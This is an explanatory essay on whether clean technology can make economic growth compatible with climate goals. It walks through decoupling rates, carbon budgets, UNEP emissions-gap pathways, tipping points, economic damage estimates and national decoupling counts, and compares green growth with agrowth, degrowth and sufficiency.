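# Can clean technology make economic growth safe for the climate in time, and should we rely on it?

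## What is the bet on green growth, and what are the alternatives?

Green growth is the policy of cutting greenhouse gas emissions fast enough to protect the climate while the economy keeps growing. It is the standard approach of governments and international economic institutions. It is a bet because it works only if clean technology displaces fossil fuels faster than growth raises energy demand. Worldwide, that has not happened yet. CO2 emissions from energy reached another record in 2025. Should governments rely on this bet, or should rich countries also accept slower growth, as several schools of researchers now propose?

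### Output, emissions and decoupling

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and "growth" here means growth in GDP after inflation. GDP is a poor guide to how well people live. The environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh (2018) points out in *Agrowth Instead of Anti- and Pro-Growth* that GDP leaves out damage from pollution but counts spending on the clean-up. It also leaves out unpaid care and housework.

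Carbon intensity is the CO2 emitted per unit of GDP. A country that produces $1,000 billion a year and emits 500 million tonnes of CO2 has a carbon intensity of half a kilogram per dollar. Suppose its GDP grows by a fifth over ten years, to $1,200 billion. If its emissions rise to 550 million tonnes, they have grown more slowly than GDP, which is called relative decoupling. If they fall to 400 million tonnes while GDP grows, that is absolute decoupling.

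The decoupling rate is the yearly percentage fall in carbon intensity, and emissions fall only when it exceeds GDP growth. GDP grows 1.8% a year in both cases, but the decoupling rate is about 0.9% in the first and 4% in the second.

The world economy has still achieved only relative decoupling. Energy-related CO2 rose by about 0.4% in 2025, to nearly 38.4 billion tonnes, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). World GDP grew by about 3.1%, according to GreentechLead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025 as Growth Slows*, which cites the same review. Carbon intensity therefore fell by about 2.6%, not quite enough to keep emissions from rising.

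Even absolute decoupling can be too slow. A country whose emissions fall by 1% a year while its economy grows has decoupled absolutely, but it may still use up its share of the carbon budget, the CO2 that humanity can emit before warming reaches a given level. Green growth therefore has to meet a stricter standard. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field by some of its leading researchers, calls it *sufficient* absolute decoupling, meaning that GDP grows while emissions and material use fall enough to keep the economy within environmental limits.

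The result also depends on which emissions a country counts. Territorial emissions are the CO2 released inside its borders. Consumption-based emissions add the CO2 from making its imports and subtract the CO2 from making its exports. Suppose that 60 of the 100 million tonnes saved in the example above came from closing steelworks and buying the same steel abroad. If the foreign mills are equally dirty, consumption-based emissions have fallen by only 40 million tonnes, because the other 60 million are now emitted abroad. Such outsourcing is one reason why *Relative and Absolute Decoupling* (2025), a critical review of the research, rates lasting absolute decoupling as rare. Some rich countries have nonetheless cut both kinds of emissions while their economies grew.

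### The Kaya identity

Energy analysts split emissions into four factors with a formula they call the Kaya identity:

CO2 emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO2 per unit of energy

It is true by definition, because each term cancels part of the next. The last two factors multiplied together are carbon intensity.

Here is how it works with round numbers close to today's. Eight billion people producing $12,500 each make a world GDP of $100 trillion. At 6 megajoules of energy per dollar and 60 grams of CO2 per megajoule, emissions are 36 billion tonnes a year. Twenty-five years later, say, 9 billion people produce $20,000 each. GDP has grown by 80%, and if nothing else changed, emissions would be about 65 billion tonnes. If energy per dollar halved, they would be about 32 billion tonnes, so 25 years of efficiency gains would do little more than offset growth.

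To cut emissions to a tenth of their starting level, the CO2 per megajoule would have to fall from 60 grams to under 7, a drop of 89%. If income per person had stayed at $12,500, the figure would still have to fall to under 11 grams, a drop of 82%.

Both sides can find support in those two figures. Energy has to become almost entirely clean with or without growth, and after that a larger GDP adds hardly any CO2 from energy. But the world with growth needs 60% more energy than the one where incomes stay frozen, so it has to build that much more clean supply in the same 25 years. The CO2 it emits in the meantime counts against the carbon budget.

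In practice, economic growth has raised emissions by more than efficiency and cleaner energy have cut them. *Emissions trends and drivers*, a chapter by the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, treats emissions as the product of population, GDP per person, energy use per unit of GDP, and emissions per unit of energy. From 2010 to 2019, rising GDP per person pushed emissions up by an average of 2.3% a year and population growth by 1.2%. Falling energy use per unit of GDP pulled them down by 2% a year, and cleaner energy by only 0.3%. The net result was a rise of about 1.2% a year.

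The mix was different in 2025. World energy demand rose by 1.3%, according to OGN's *Solar leads global energy demand growth in 2025, followed by gas*, so energy per unit of GDP fell by about 1.7% and CO2 per unit of energy by about 0.9%. Green growth depends most on the second decline, which was about three times the 2010s average, though one year with mild weather in some regions proves little.

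The formula is only accounting, so it does not show what would happen if one factor changed. A 1% rise in income per person may raise emissions by less than 1% if higher income helps to lower energy use per dollar, as a co-author of an earlier IPCC chapter explains in Stochastic Trend's *The Global Kaya Identity* (2014). The frozen-income example above assumes that efficiency would improve just as quickly without growth. Defenders of growth can reply that growing economies replace their machines and power stations sooner and can better afford clean ones.

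### Four positions

The European Union, the World Bank and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, all back green growth, according to an article in The Conversation by researchers who conducted a 2023 survey of the field. *Reimagining growth futures* (Hasselbalch and Larsen, 2026) names individual supporters, including the economist Paul Krugman, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie and, well to the left of both, Noam Chomsky and Robert Pollin. Chomsky and Pollin want a Green New Deal that combines climate investment with jobs and higher living standards for poor people.

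Nicholas Stern, the economist behind the 2006 Stern Review of climate change, bases his case for green growth on investment. In the London School of Economics interview *Why climate action is the economic opportunity we must seize* (2025), he calls for governments to borrow for clean infrastructure and use that public money to attract private money. He expects this to bring cheaper energy, healthier people and cities with breathable air.

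Stern sees the largest opportunity in poorer countries. India has yet to build most of the infrastructure it will have by mid-century, so it can skip the dirty stage that rich countries went through. Stern argues that rich countries owe help with the finance because their past emissions have made development harder for everyone else. Stern told LSE Business Review that it is a mistake to think the world must end growth to manage climate change.

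Under agrowth, governments are indifferent to GDP. They adopt the climate policies they need and accept whatever growth results. Van den Bergh proposed the idea in 2011, partly for political reasons. Voters and politicians resist strict climate policy because they fear it will hurt growth, and economists have failed to talk them out of this fear. If growth stopped being a condition of every policy, the fear would lose its force.

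Van den Bergh also argues that governments should be indifferent to growth because it may or may not be compatible with a safe environment. If the two conflict, a government set on high growth will miss its environmental goals, and if they are compatible, one set on shrinking the economy will give up welfare for nothing. An indifferent government does not have to know which is true. Under agrowth, poor countries may well need to grow, and rich ones should expect low growth until their energy is clean.

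One difficulty is that today's economies depend on growth. Kallis and colleagues warn that unemployment, inequality and debt can rise without it, and that a government cannot avoid these problems by ignoring GDP. Van den Bergh answers that the evidence linking employment to growth is weak, and that employment depends more on factors such as how well people's education matches the available jobs.

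Degrowth goes further by calling for a planned and fairly shared reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Its advocates, including the anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, expect GDP to fall as a result, but that is not their aim. They would shrink the less necessary and more damaging industries and expand useful ones. To keep people secure as this happens, they propose shorter working hours, a job guarantee, universal basic services and taxes on wealth. Degrowth belongs to a wider family of policies, called post-growth, that stop treating GDP growth as a goal.

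On this view, low-income countries should raise production as much as they need to reach the social outcomes of rich countries. Kallis and colleagues add that rich economies draw large net flows of labour, energy and materials from poorer ones, so shrinking rich economies could leave more of these resources for poorer countries. They also acknowledge that countries that depend on exports to rich ones could be hurt when demand there falls.

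Kallis and colleagues claim less about technology than their opponents often suppose. They accept that a growing economy can reach net zero, the point at which removals balance the remaining emissions. But they argue that growth makes this harder, and that a cautious planner would not rely on unprecedented rates of change to protect the climate.

Van den Bergh objects that degrowth targets total output, which is only indirectly linked to emissions, rather than the carbon in each product. It could therefore greatly reduce welfare without solving the climate problem. Degrowth advocates reply that they would shrink production selectively, which answers part of the objection. But if most of the emissions cuts come from selecting by carbon content, it is less clear what reducing total output adds.

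A fourth position, sufficiency, starts from what people need. It means reducing demand for high-emission goods and services while securing enough for everyone, with no target for GDP in either direction. It is closest to "Doughnut" economics, associated with the economist Kate Raworth, and the related field of wellbeing economics. Kallis and colleagues classify both as post-growth, but both differ in emphasis from degrowth, whose advocates expect output to fall. Six governments (Scotland, Wales, Iceland, New Zealand, Finland and Canada) have joined a Wellbeing Economy partnership that leans towards this position, though none of them has given up on growth.

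For rich countries, sufficiency means good public services, less inequality and less wasteful consumption. Poor countries would pursue health, schooling and energy access directly instead of waiting for growth to deliver them. Kallis and colleagues cite a modelling study in which 10 billion people live decently on an amount of energy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. No country has yet met its people's needs within its fair share of environmental limits, although Costa Rica comes close.

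### What climate policy researchers think

King, Savin and Drews (2023), in *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, tried to measure how many experts hold each view. In late 2021 they emailed 15,070 addresses of people who had recently published on climate policy, and 789 replied. Respondents rated three statements from 1 to 7: that continued growth is essential for life satisfaction, that growth is necessary to pay for environmental protection, and that rich countries may have to give up growth so that poor people can reach a fair standard of living. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the 764 complete replies into three clusters by similarity of answers. They interpreted the clusters as green growth (27%), agrowth (45%) and degrowth (28%).

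The two sceptical clusters included 86% of researchers from the EU and 84% of those from other OECD countries outside North America, while more than half of those from outside the OECD favoured green growth. Support was lower among respondents from richer countries, although national income per person explained only about 8% of the variation in positions. Economists and engineers were the most supportive of green growth, and social scientists outside economics were the most doubtful.

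There are reasons to be cautious about the headline that 73% of experts doubt green growth. Only about 5% of the people contacted replied, and nearly half of the classified respondents came from the EU. None of the three statements is about whether emissions can fall fast enough in a growing economy. Someone who thinks that solar power will solve the problem, but that more income does little for happiness in Sweden, could easily be placed in the agrowth cluster. Earlier surveys that van den Bergh reports compared support for the strategies themselves, and green growth was the most popular among both scientists and the public.

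The gap between the answers of researchers in rich and poor countries is probably the more solid finding. People in countries that still need roads, clinics and power lines have more to lose from giving up growth, and their researchers' answers reflect this.

The groups were less divided on policy. Degrowth supporters were about twice as likely as green-growth supporters to give a higher rating to direct regulation, such as standards and bans, and they thought much less of emissions trading and research subsidies. King and colleagues found no significant difference in how the three groups rated a carbon tax.

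### What the camps disagree about

Hasselbalch and Larsen argue that the literature does not really divide into the two big camps, and they map it along nine dimensions instead. Four concern national institutions: who drives change, whether it comes from above or below, how far the state plans the economy, and how democratic the system is. Three concern the world order: economic integration, whether the policies suit every country, and redistribution between countries. The last two are attitudes to technology and to the place of growth in history.

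Each camp includes opposing views on nearly all of these points. Green growth covers William Nordhaus's uniform carbon price, which leaves the rest to markets, as well as the subsidies of America's Inflation Reduction Act and China's state-led programme. Degrowth covers both self-sufficient local communities and global planning with digital technology. Some members of both camps, however, agree that the necessary technology already exists and the task is to deploy and share it. In *Green growth versus degrowth is a false choice* (Prospect, 2026), Larsen suggests asking which activities should grow and which should shrink.

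The map helps readers avoid caricaturing the camps, but it doesn't show how common each view is, because Hasselbalch and Larsen chose examples to show the range of views. They also name the need for growth as the central difference between the camps, yet none of the map's nine dimensions covers it. Two people can agree about planning, trade and democracy and still disagree about whether rich economies can keep expanding.

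Serious defenders of green growth want carbon prices, regulation or public investment on a very large scale, rather than leaving the climate to markets and technology alone. Most of their critics want these policies too. The two sides disagree about how fast clean technology can cut emissions, and about whether strong technology policy is enough or economic output must also be restrained.

Van den Bergh reports that holding warming to 2°C with GDP per person growing by 1.5% a year would require carbon intensity to fall by 4.4% a year until 2050. With zero growth, it would have to fall by 2.9% a year. Stopping growth would thus reduce the required rate by about a third, and the rest would have to come from cleaner technology and changes in what people buy. The calculation dates from 2016, and emissions have risen since, so both rates would be higher now. Global carbon intensity fell by 2.6%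 in 2025, which is less than either rate.

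## How fast must emissions fall, and what is climate collapse?

Clean technology arrives "in time" if the world stops adding CO2 to the air before its total emissions push warming past a chosen limit. This definition requires a limit and a probability of staying within it. People who disagree about green growth often have different limits in mind, and a pace of emissions cuts that is fast enough for 2°C is far too slow for 1.5°C. "Climate collapse" is even vaguer, because people use it to mean melting ice sheets, a poorer world economy or the end of organised society.

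### Why total emissions matter

Warming depends much more on the total CO2 that people have emitted since the industrial revolution than on emissions in any one year. Land and oceans took up 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The rest stayed in the air, where much of it will remain for centuries.

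If net emissions stopped tomorrow, the oceans would go on absorbing CO2, which would cool the surface. But as the deep ocean warmed, it would draw less heat away from the surface. These two effects roughly cancel, so the surface temperature would stay about the same. A tonne of CO2 therefore adds about the same warming whenever it is emitted. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

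This is why scientists can give a carbon budget for each level of warming. Methane is different because most of it breaks down within a couple of decades. A CO2 budget therefore depends on assumptions about how far emissions of methane and other gases will fall, which is one reason estimates differ.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, it will pass 1.5°C around 2030. The 1.5°C limit refers to long-term warming, so a single year above it does not breach it.

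### How much CO2 is left

The world will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly account by an international network of researchers. Of this, 38.2 billion tonnes will come from fossil fuels and industry, and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. The remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, and CSIRO also gives the budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C.

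| Warming limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years left at 2026 emissions | Years to reach zero in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 | 24 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 | 48 |

The last column is calculated from the area of a triangle. If yearly emissions fall in a straight line from E to zero over T years, they add up to half of E × T. Setting that equal to the budget B gives T = 2B/E. For 1.5°C, T is 300 divided by 43.3, or about seven years. Emissions would have to fall by more than 6 billion tonnes every year, about three times the fall in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy.

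Each year of delay at today's emissions shortens the time available for a steady decline to zero by two years. To stay within the 1.7°C budget, a steady decline that starts in 2027 must cut emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes a year and reach zero around 2050. If the decline starts in 2032, about 290 billion tonnes of the budget are left, so emissions must fall by 3.2 billion tonnes a year and reach zero in under 14 years.

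Estimates of the remaining carbon budgets are uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the 1.5°C budget at about 130 billion tonnes, 20 billion less than *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) estimates. A difference of 20 billion tonnes is large for 1.5°C but matters little for 2°C. The 2025 edition of the Global Carbon Budget gave 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The 2026 figures are only 15 and 20 billion lower, although the world emitted over 40 billion tonnes in the meantime, so researchers must also have revised their estimates upwards. Even current emissions are uncertain. The 2026 edition estimates 42.8 billion tonnes for 2025, give or take 3.2 billion.

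Global CO2 emissions may be close to declining, but the decline has not clearly begun. Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil CO2 will fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Oil emissions fell by 1.9%, but emissions from land use rose, so total CO2 still went up. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, says that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change caused it.

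### What the UN's paths require

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' plans with the emissions cuts needed in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The blog Desdemona Despair reproduces the 2026 executive summary in its post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP counts all greenhouse gases, converting methane and the others into the amount of CO2 that would cause similar warming. On this measure, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

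If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C this century and keep rising afterwards, according to UNEP projections reported in The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). If countries deliver all their pledges for 2030 and 2035 and make similar efforts later, the figure is 2.6°C. Meeting every net-zero target as well would bring it to 2.1°C. A year earlier, UNEP had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The outlook worsened because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because researchers revised their figures for past emissions.

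UNEP has given up on staying below 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It now uses a "lowest possible" overshoot path, which has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7 to 1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning it to 1.5°C by 2100. To meet this path, greenhouse gas emissions must fall 18% below 2025 levels by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Net CO2 emissions must reach zero around 2050, which is also when the straight line for 1.7°C ends. The return to 1.5°C depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible.

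Current pledges, delivered in full, would cut emissions by only 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. In 2035 the world would still emit 16 billion tonnes more than on the lowest-overshoot path. Measured against the 1.5°C path that UNEP used a year ago, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the UNEP report, warns that the smaller gap is not progress, because it shrank only when UNEP switched to a worse benchmark.

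"Lowest possible" means lowest under the modellers' assumptions, not a physical minimum. Rogelj explains that the modellers kept the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear, hydropower and underground CO2 storage in line with current trends and planned projects. They also set limits to protect food supplies and biodiversity. Warming could peak lower if clean technology spread faster, or energy demand fell further, than the modellers assumed.

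UNEP also gives a path with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. It requires emissions cuts of 11% by 2030, 24% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. These cuts are much easier to achieve, so whether green growth looks feasible depends heavily on which of the two paths is the target.

### The decoupling rate this implies

On the lowest-overshoot path, emissions in 2035 are 55% of their 2025 level. That requires a compound fall of 5.8% a year. UNEP gives an average of 5.7%, probably because it used unrounded figures.

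The faster GDP grows, the higher the decoupling rate needed for a given cut in emissions. If emissions must fall by 5.8% in a year when GDP grows by 3%, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by 8.5%, since 0.942/1.03 is about 0.915. The table gives the required rate for three paths and three rates of world growth, using each path's cut by 2035.

| Path to 2035 | Yearly fall with no growth | With 1.5% growth | With 3% growth |
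|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overshoot (45% cut) | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Peak of 1.9°C (24% cut) | 2.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Pledges, delivered in full (15% cut) | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.5% |

In 2025 carbon intensity fell by about 2.6% while world GDP grew by about 3.1%. If GDP keeps growing at that pace, carbon intensity will have to fall faster than it did in 2025 even to meet the pledges, and more than three times as fast as in 2025 to follow the lowest-overshoot path.

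Ending growth would not be enough for the lowest-overshoot path either, because emissions would still have to fall by 5.8% a year, more than twice the 2025 rate of decoupling. It would come very close to being enough for the 1.9°C path if decoupling continued at 2.6% a year. This assumes that clean technology would spread as fast without growth and that poor countries would stop growing too, which advocates of degrowth do not want.

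These rates are approximate. They cover all greenhouse gases, while carbon intensity counts only CO2. Methane from livestock and nitrous oxide from fertiliser are hard to eliminate, so most modelled paths cut CO2 faster than total greenhouse gas emissions, and the rates for CO2 alone would probably be higher. The rates also vary across UNEP's models, from 3.4% to 8.7% a year for the lowest-overshoot path.

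The pace of cuts must also increase over time, which the ten-year average doesn't show. Emissions on the lowest-overshoot path fall by 3.9% a year until 2030, 7.7% a year in the five years after that, and nearly 11% a year in the late 2030s. The largest one-year fall in fossil CO2 since 1960 was 5.7%, in 2020, and emissions soon rose again. That fall came from keeping people at home while cars, power stations and boilers stayed the same, so it gives a sense of the scale of the cuts but is a poor guide to how fast a planned transition could go.

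### Collapse as tipping points

In the first sense of climate collapse, part of the Earth's system passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going even if warming stops. As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, it sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, and melts faster. In West Antarctica, much of the ice rests on ground that slopes down inland, so when the ice edge retreats, it exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster.

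David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. Their best estimate of the tipping point was 1.5°C for both ice sheets, with ranges of 0.8 to 3°C for Greenland and 1 to 3°C for West Antarctica. The world may already have passed one of these thresholds, or may still be more than a degree below both. The researchers estimated that the melting would take about 2,000 years in West Antarctica and 10,000 in Greenland, though it could be several times faster. Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres.

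Ice sheets melt slowly, so one may not tip if temperatures exceed its threshold only briefly during overshoot. This is one reason UNEP wants overshoot to be short as well as small.

Coral reefs respond much faster. Heat makes corals expel the algae that feed them, and if heatwaves return before the reef recovers, the corals die. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by an international team led by Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, put the threshold for warm-water reefs at about 1.2°C (range 1 to 1.5°C). Warming has already passed 1.2°C. The IPCC concluded in 2018 that 70 to 90% of these reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. The evidence is stronger for coral than for any other tipping point, because the losses are already visible.

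Scientists disagree most about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt and make the water less likely to sink. A weaker current then brings less salt, which weakens it further. A shutdown would sharply cool north-western Europe and shift tropical rains. The IPCC judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that the circulation would not collapse before 2100.

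In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of method with different data and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The danger is real, but no one can yet predict when a collapse would happen.

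The frozen soils of the Arctic permafrost hold a great deal of carbon, and as they thaw, microbes turn some of it into CO2 and methane. Few scientists expect one global threshold for this thaw, because it happens at different temperatures in different places. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that each degree of warming would release about 66 billion tonnes of CO2 from permafrost by 2100, with a range of roughly 11 to 150 billion. The central estimate equals about a year and a half of current human emissions. That would shrink the carbon budgets but would not cause runaway warming on its own.

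### Collapse as economic damage

The second sense is a large and lasting loss of income. Economists agree that warming causes such losses, but their largest estimates are many times their smallest. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus (2024) put the loss at 3.1% of world output at 3°C of warming. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) estimated that unchecked warming would leave average incomes about 23% lower in 2100 than they would otherwise be. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) found that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by 12%.

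Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether a hot year lowers an economy's output temporarily or permanently. Suppose each year of heat lowers output by 0.2%. If the economy recovers from each loss the following year, output stays 0.2% lower. If it never recovers, the losses add up to about 14% after 75 years. Past data don't settle the question because year-to-year weather is an imperfect stand-in for permanent warming. Bilal and Känzig got their higher figure by studying changes in global temperature, which they link more strongly to extreme weather than changes in a single country's temperature.

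In the best-known recent estimate, *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz calculated that past and near-term emissions would cut incomes by 19% within about 25 years. Critics found that removing faulty data from Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The three researchers corrected the data, changed their method and put the mid-century loss at 17%. Bad data inflated the 2100 estimate far more than the mid-century one.

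All these losses are relative to a future economy larger than today's. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 75 years, it would be 4.4 times its present size, and with a 23% loss it would still be 3.4 times its present size. Defenders of growth can fairly say that this is not collapse, but hot, poor countries lose most, which a world average hides. Most of the models also leave out tipping points, and GDP leaves out much of what people value, including their lives. In 2022 the IPCC declined to give a range for global damage because the methods for estimating it are too different to compare. We can be confident that damage rises with warming, but not in any particular estimate of how much.

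### Collapse as the breakdown of societies

The third sense is a loss of social order, in which states can no longer keep people fed and safe. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo describe three cases. In the mildest, some vulnerable places collapse while others cope. In the second, large cities and some national governments collapse, and those that remain struggle with hunger, war and disease. In the worst, civilisation collapses everywhere.

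The UNEP report on overshoot warns that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun," according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific and turn fresh water salty.

The evidence on violence is weaker. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) questioned eleven experts with opposing views for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. The experts agreed that climate had affected some conflicts, but ranked poverty, weak states and a history of violence as much more important. On average they gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially raise the risk of conflict, and 26% for 4°C. These are expert judgements about conflict within countries, not about the end of civilisation.

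No one has reliably estimated how likely global breakdown is. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more and how crop failures, war and financial crises could worsen one another. The worst cases do deserve more study, but the lack of research is not evidence that they are likely, and the risk of human extinction is a separate question.

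### Why collapse has no single date

These harms start at different temperatures and develop at different speeds. Reefs are dying now, an ice sheet could pass its threshold in the next few decades and then take thousands of years to melt, and economic losses build up gradually. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist at the University of Victoria, told Fortune (2026) that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

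The carbon budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C differ by 885 billion tonnes of CO2, so each tenth of a degree between them corresponds to about 177 billion tonnes, or four years of current emissions. UNEP's rule of thumb is similar, at around 0.1°C for every five years. Because the thresholds are uncertain, each extra tenth raises the chance of crossing one.

If we rely on green growth and clean technology arrives ten years late, warming peaks roughly 0.2°C higher. That would harm many people and could push an ice sheet past its tipping point, but the outcome would still be far better than the 2.8°C of warming that UNEP expects from current policies.

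## Have economies grown while their emissions fell?

Dozens of countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew, and the number is rising. Global emissions have nearly stopped growing but are not yet falling. Researchers disagree about how many of the national cases are real and whether any country is cutting emissions fast enough.

### The world

Total CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and land use grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, down from 1.7% a year in the previous decade, according to Global Carbon Budget.

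The world economy has grown by just under 28% since 2015, according to *Paris Agreement at ten* from the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank. That is about 2.5% a year. With emissions growing by about 0.3% a year, CO2 per unit of GDP fell by about 2.1% a year (1.003/1.025 ≈ 0.979), which is the decoupling rate. If GDP grew equally fast in the previous decade, the decoupling rate was only about 0.8% a year.

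The result depends partly on how economists add up the world's output. If they adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, China and India count for more and world growth is higher. The ecological economist Simon Mair, in *Can we really have green growth?*, uses data adjusted this way, in which the world economy has grown by about 3.1% a year since 1990. Growth at that pace would put recent decoupling at about 2.7% a year, still well short of the 4.5% that countries' current pledges require if GDP grows by 3%.

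Part of the slowdown came from a fall in emissions from deforestation and other land-use change over the past decade, not from clean technology. Fossil CO2 emissions alone grew by 0.8% a year over the decade, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), down from around 3% a year in the 2000s. GDP grew by 2.5% a year, so the decoupling rate was about 1.7%.

### Counting countries

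ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) is the most widely reported count of countries whose economies grew while their emissions fell. It covers 113 countries, which produce over 97% of world GDP and 93% of emissions, and it uses consumption-based data, so a country gets no credit for moving its factories abroad. It counts 43 such countries between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 between 2006 and 2015. These 43 produce 46% of world GDP and 36% of emissions.

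ECIU announced a much larger figure, that 92% of the world economy had decoupled, and newspapers reported that growth and emissions were no longer linked. ECIU divided each country's emissions growth factor by its GDP growth factor. If emissions rose by 20% and GDP by 25%, the result is 1.20/1.25, or 0.96, and anything below 1 counts as decoupling. The 92% therefore includes both relative and absolute decoupling. Frances Green explains in ECIU's announcement, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, that the figure includes China and India, though the emissions of both rose.

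Subtracting one group from the other shows that countries with only relative decoupling produce about 46% of world GDP but 53% of CO2 emissions. ECIU counts these countries as decoupled even though their emissions are higher than they were in 2015.

The 43 absolute decouplers are a better measure of progress, although the group includes countries whose emissions barely fell. When ECIU repeated the analysis with different start and end years, the group's share of world emissions changed by only a few percentage points. Some of the countries are not rich, including Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Jordan and Mozambique, where emissions had grown faster than GDP before they started to fall.

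Other researchers get different totals because they use different methods. The Global Carbon Budget team counts only statistically significant falls in fossil CO2 emitted within each country's borders. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond-Bara, 2024) compares income per person with emissions per person in 164 countries. Hubacek, Chen and colleagues (2021) used consumption-based data for 116 countries, but looked at only three years.

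| Count | Period | Emissions | Countries with falling emissions and growing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECIU | 2006–2015 | Consumption-based CO2 | 32 of 113 |
| ECIU | 2015–2023 | Consumption-based CO2 | 43 of 113 |
| CSIRO, for the Global Carbon Budget | 2006–2015 | Territorial fossil CO2 | 22 |
| CSIRO, for the Global Carbon Budget | 2016–2025 | Territorial fossil CO2 | 40 |
| Hubacek and colleagues | 2015–2018 | Consumption-based CO2 | 23 of 116 |
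| Freire González and colleagues | Data to 2018 | CO2 per person | 49 of 164 |

Both sources that compare decades find an increase in the number of countries whose economies grew while their emissions fell. The 40 countries in the Global Carbon Budget's count emit 26% of the world's fossil CO2. The count rises to 59 for the shorter period from 2019 to 2025, although not all of those falls in emissions are significant.

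China will have more effect on the world total than all the small countries on these lists. It emits 32% of the world's fossil CO2, and Global Carbon Budget projects that its emissions will fall by 0.9% in 2026, after two years of slow growth. If that fall lasts, countries with falling emissions will account for well over half of the world total. India's emissions, 8% of the total, are projected to rise by 4.4%.

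### Do the falls last?

The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions used data from Hubacek and colleagues. In its chapter on emissions trends, the IPCC reports that of 32 countries that achieved absolute decoupling from 2010 to 2015, only 10 kept it up over the next three years. According to the chapter, absolute decoupling is "not sufficient" to stay within the carbon budget for 1.5°C or 2°C.

The French economist Timothée Parrique, a prominent advocate of degrowth, reviewed this part of the report line by line in *Decoupling in the IPCC AR6 WGIII* (2022). He checked the nine studies that the IPCC cited for its statement that countries can decouple. By his reading, two argue the opposite, three found mostly relative decoupling in particular places, two are about other subjects (one of them delivery trucks), one is a two-page commentary, and one is a modelling exercise that assumes a worldwide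 carbon price.

Parrique also compared the chapter with the summary for policymakers, which governments approve. The summary leaves out the warning and instead notes that at least 18 countries have cut emissions for more than ten years, some by about 4% a year for several years in a row. He concludes that the science counts against green growth and that the IPCC presented it too hopefully.

He is right about the citations and the change of tone. But the claim that countries can decouple does not depend on those nine studies, because the same chapter includes Hubacek and colleagues' results for 23 countries that did. He also reads too much into "not sufficient". A country that decouples slowly will still use up its carbon budget, but that doesn't show that a country cutting emissions by 6% a year will too.

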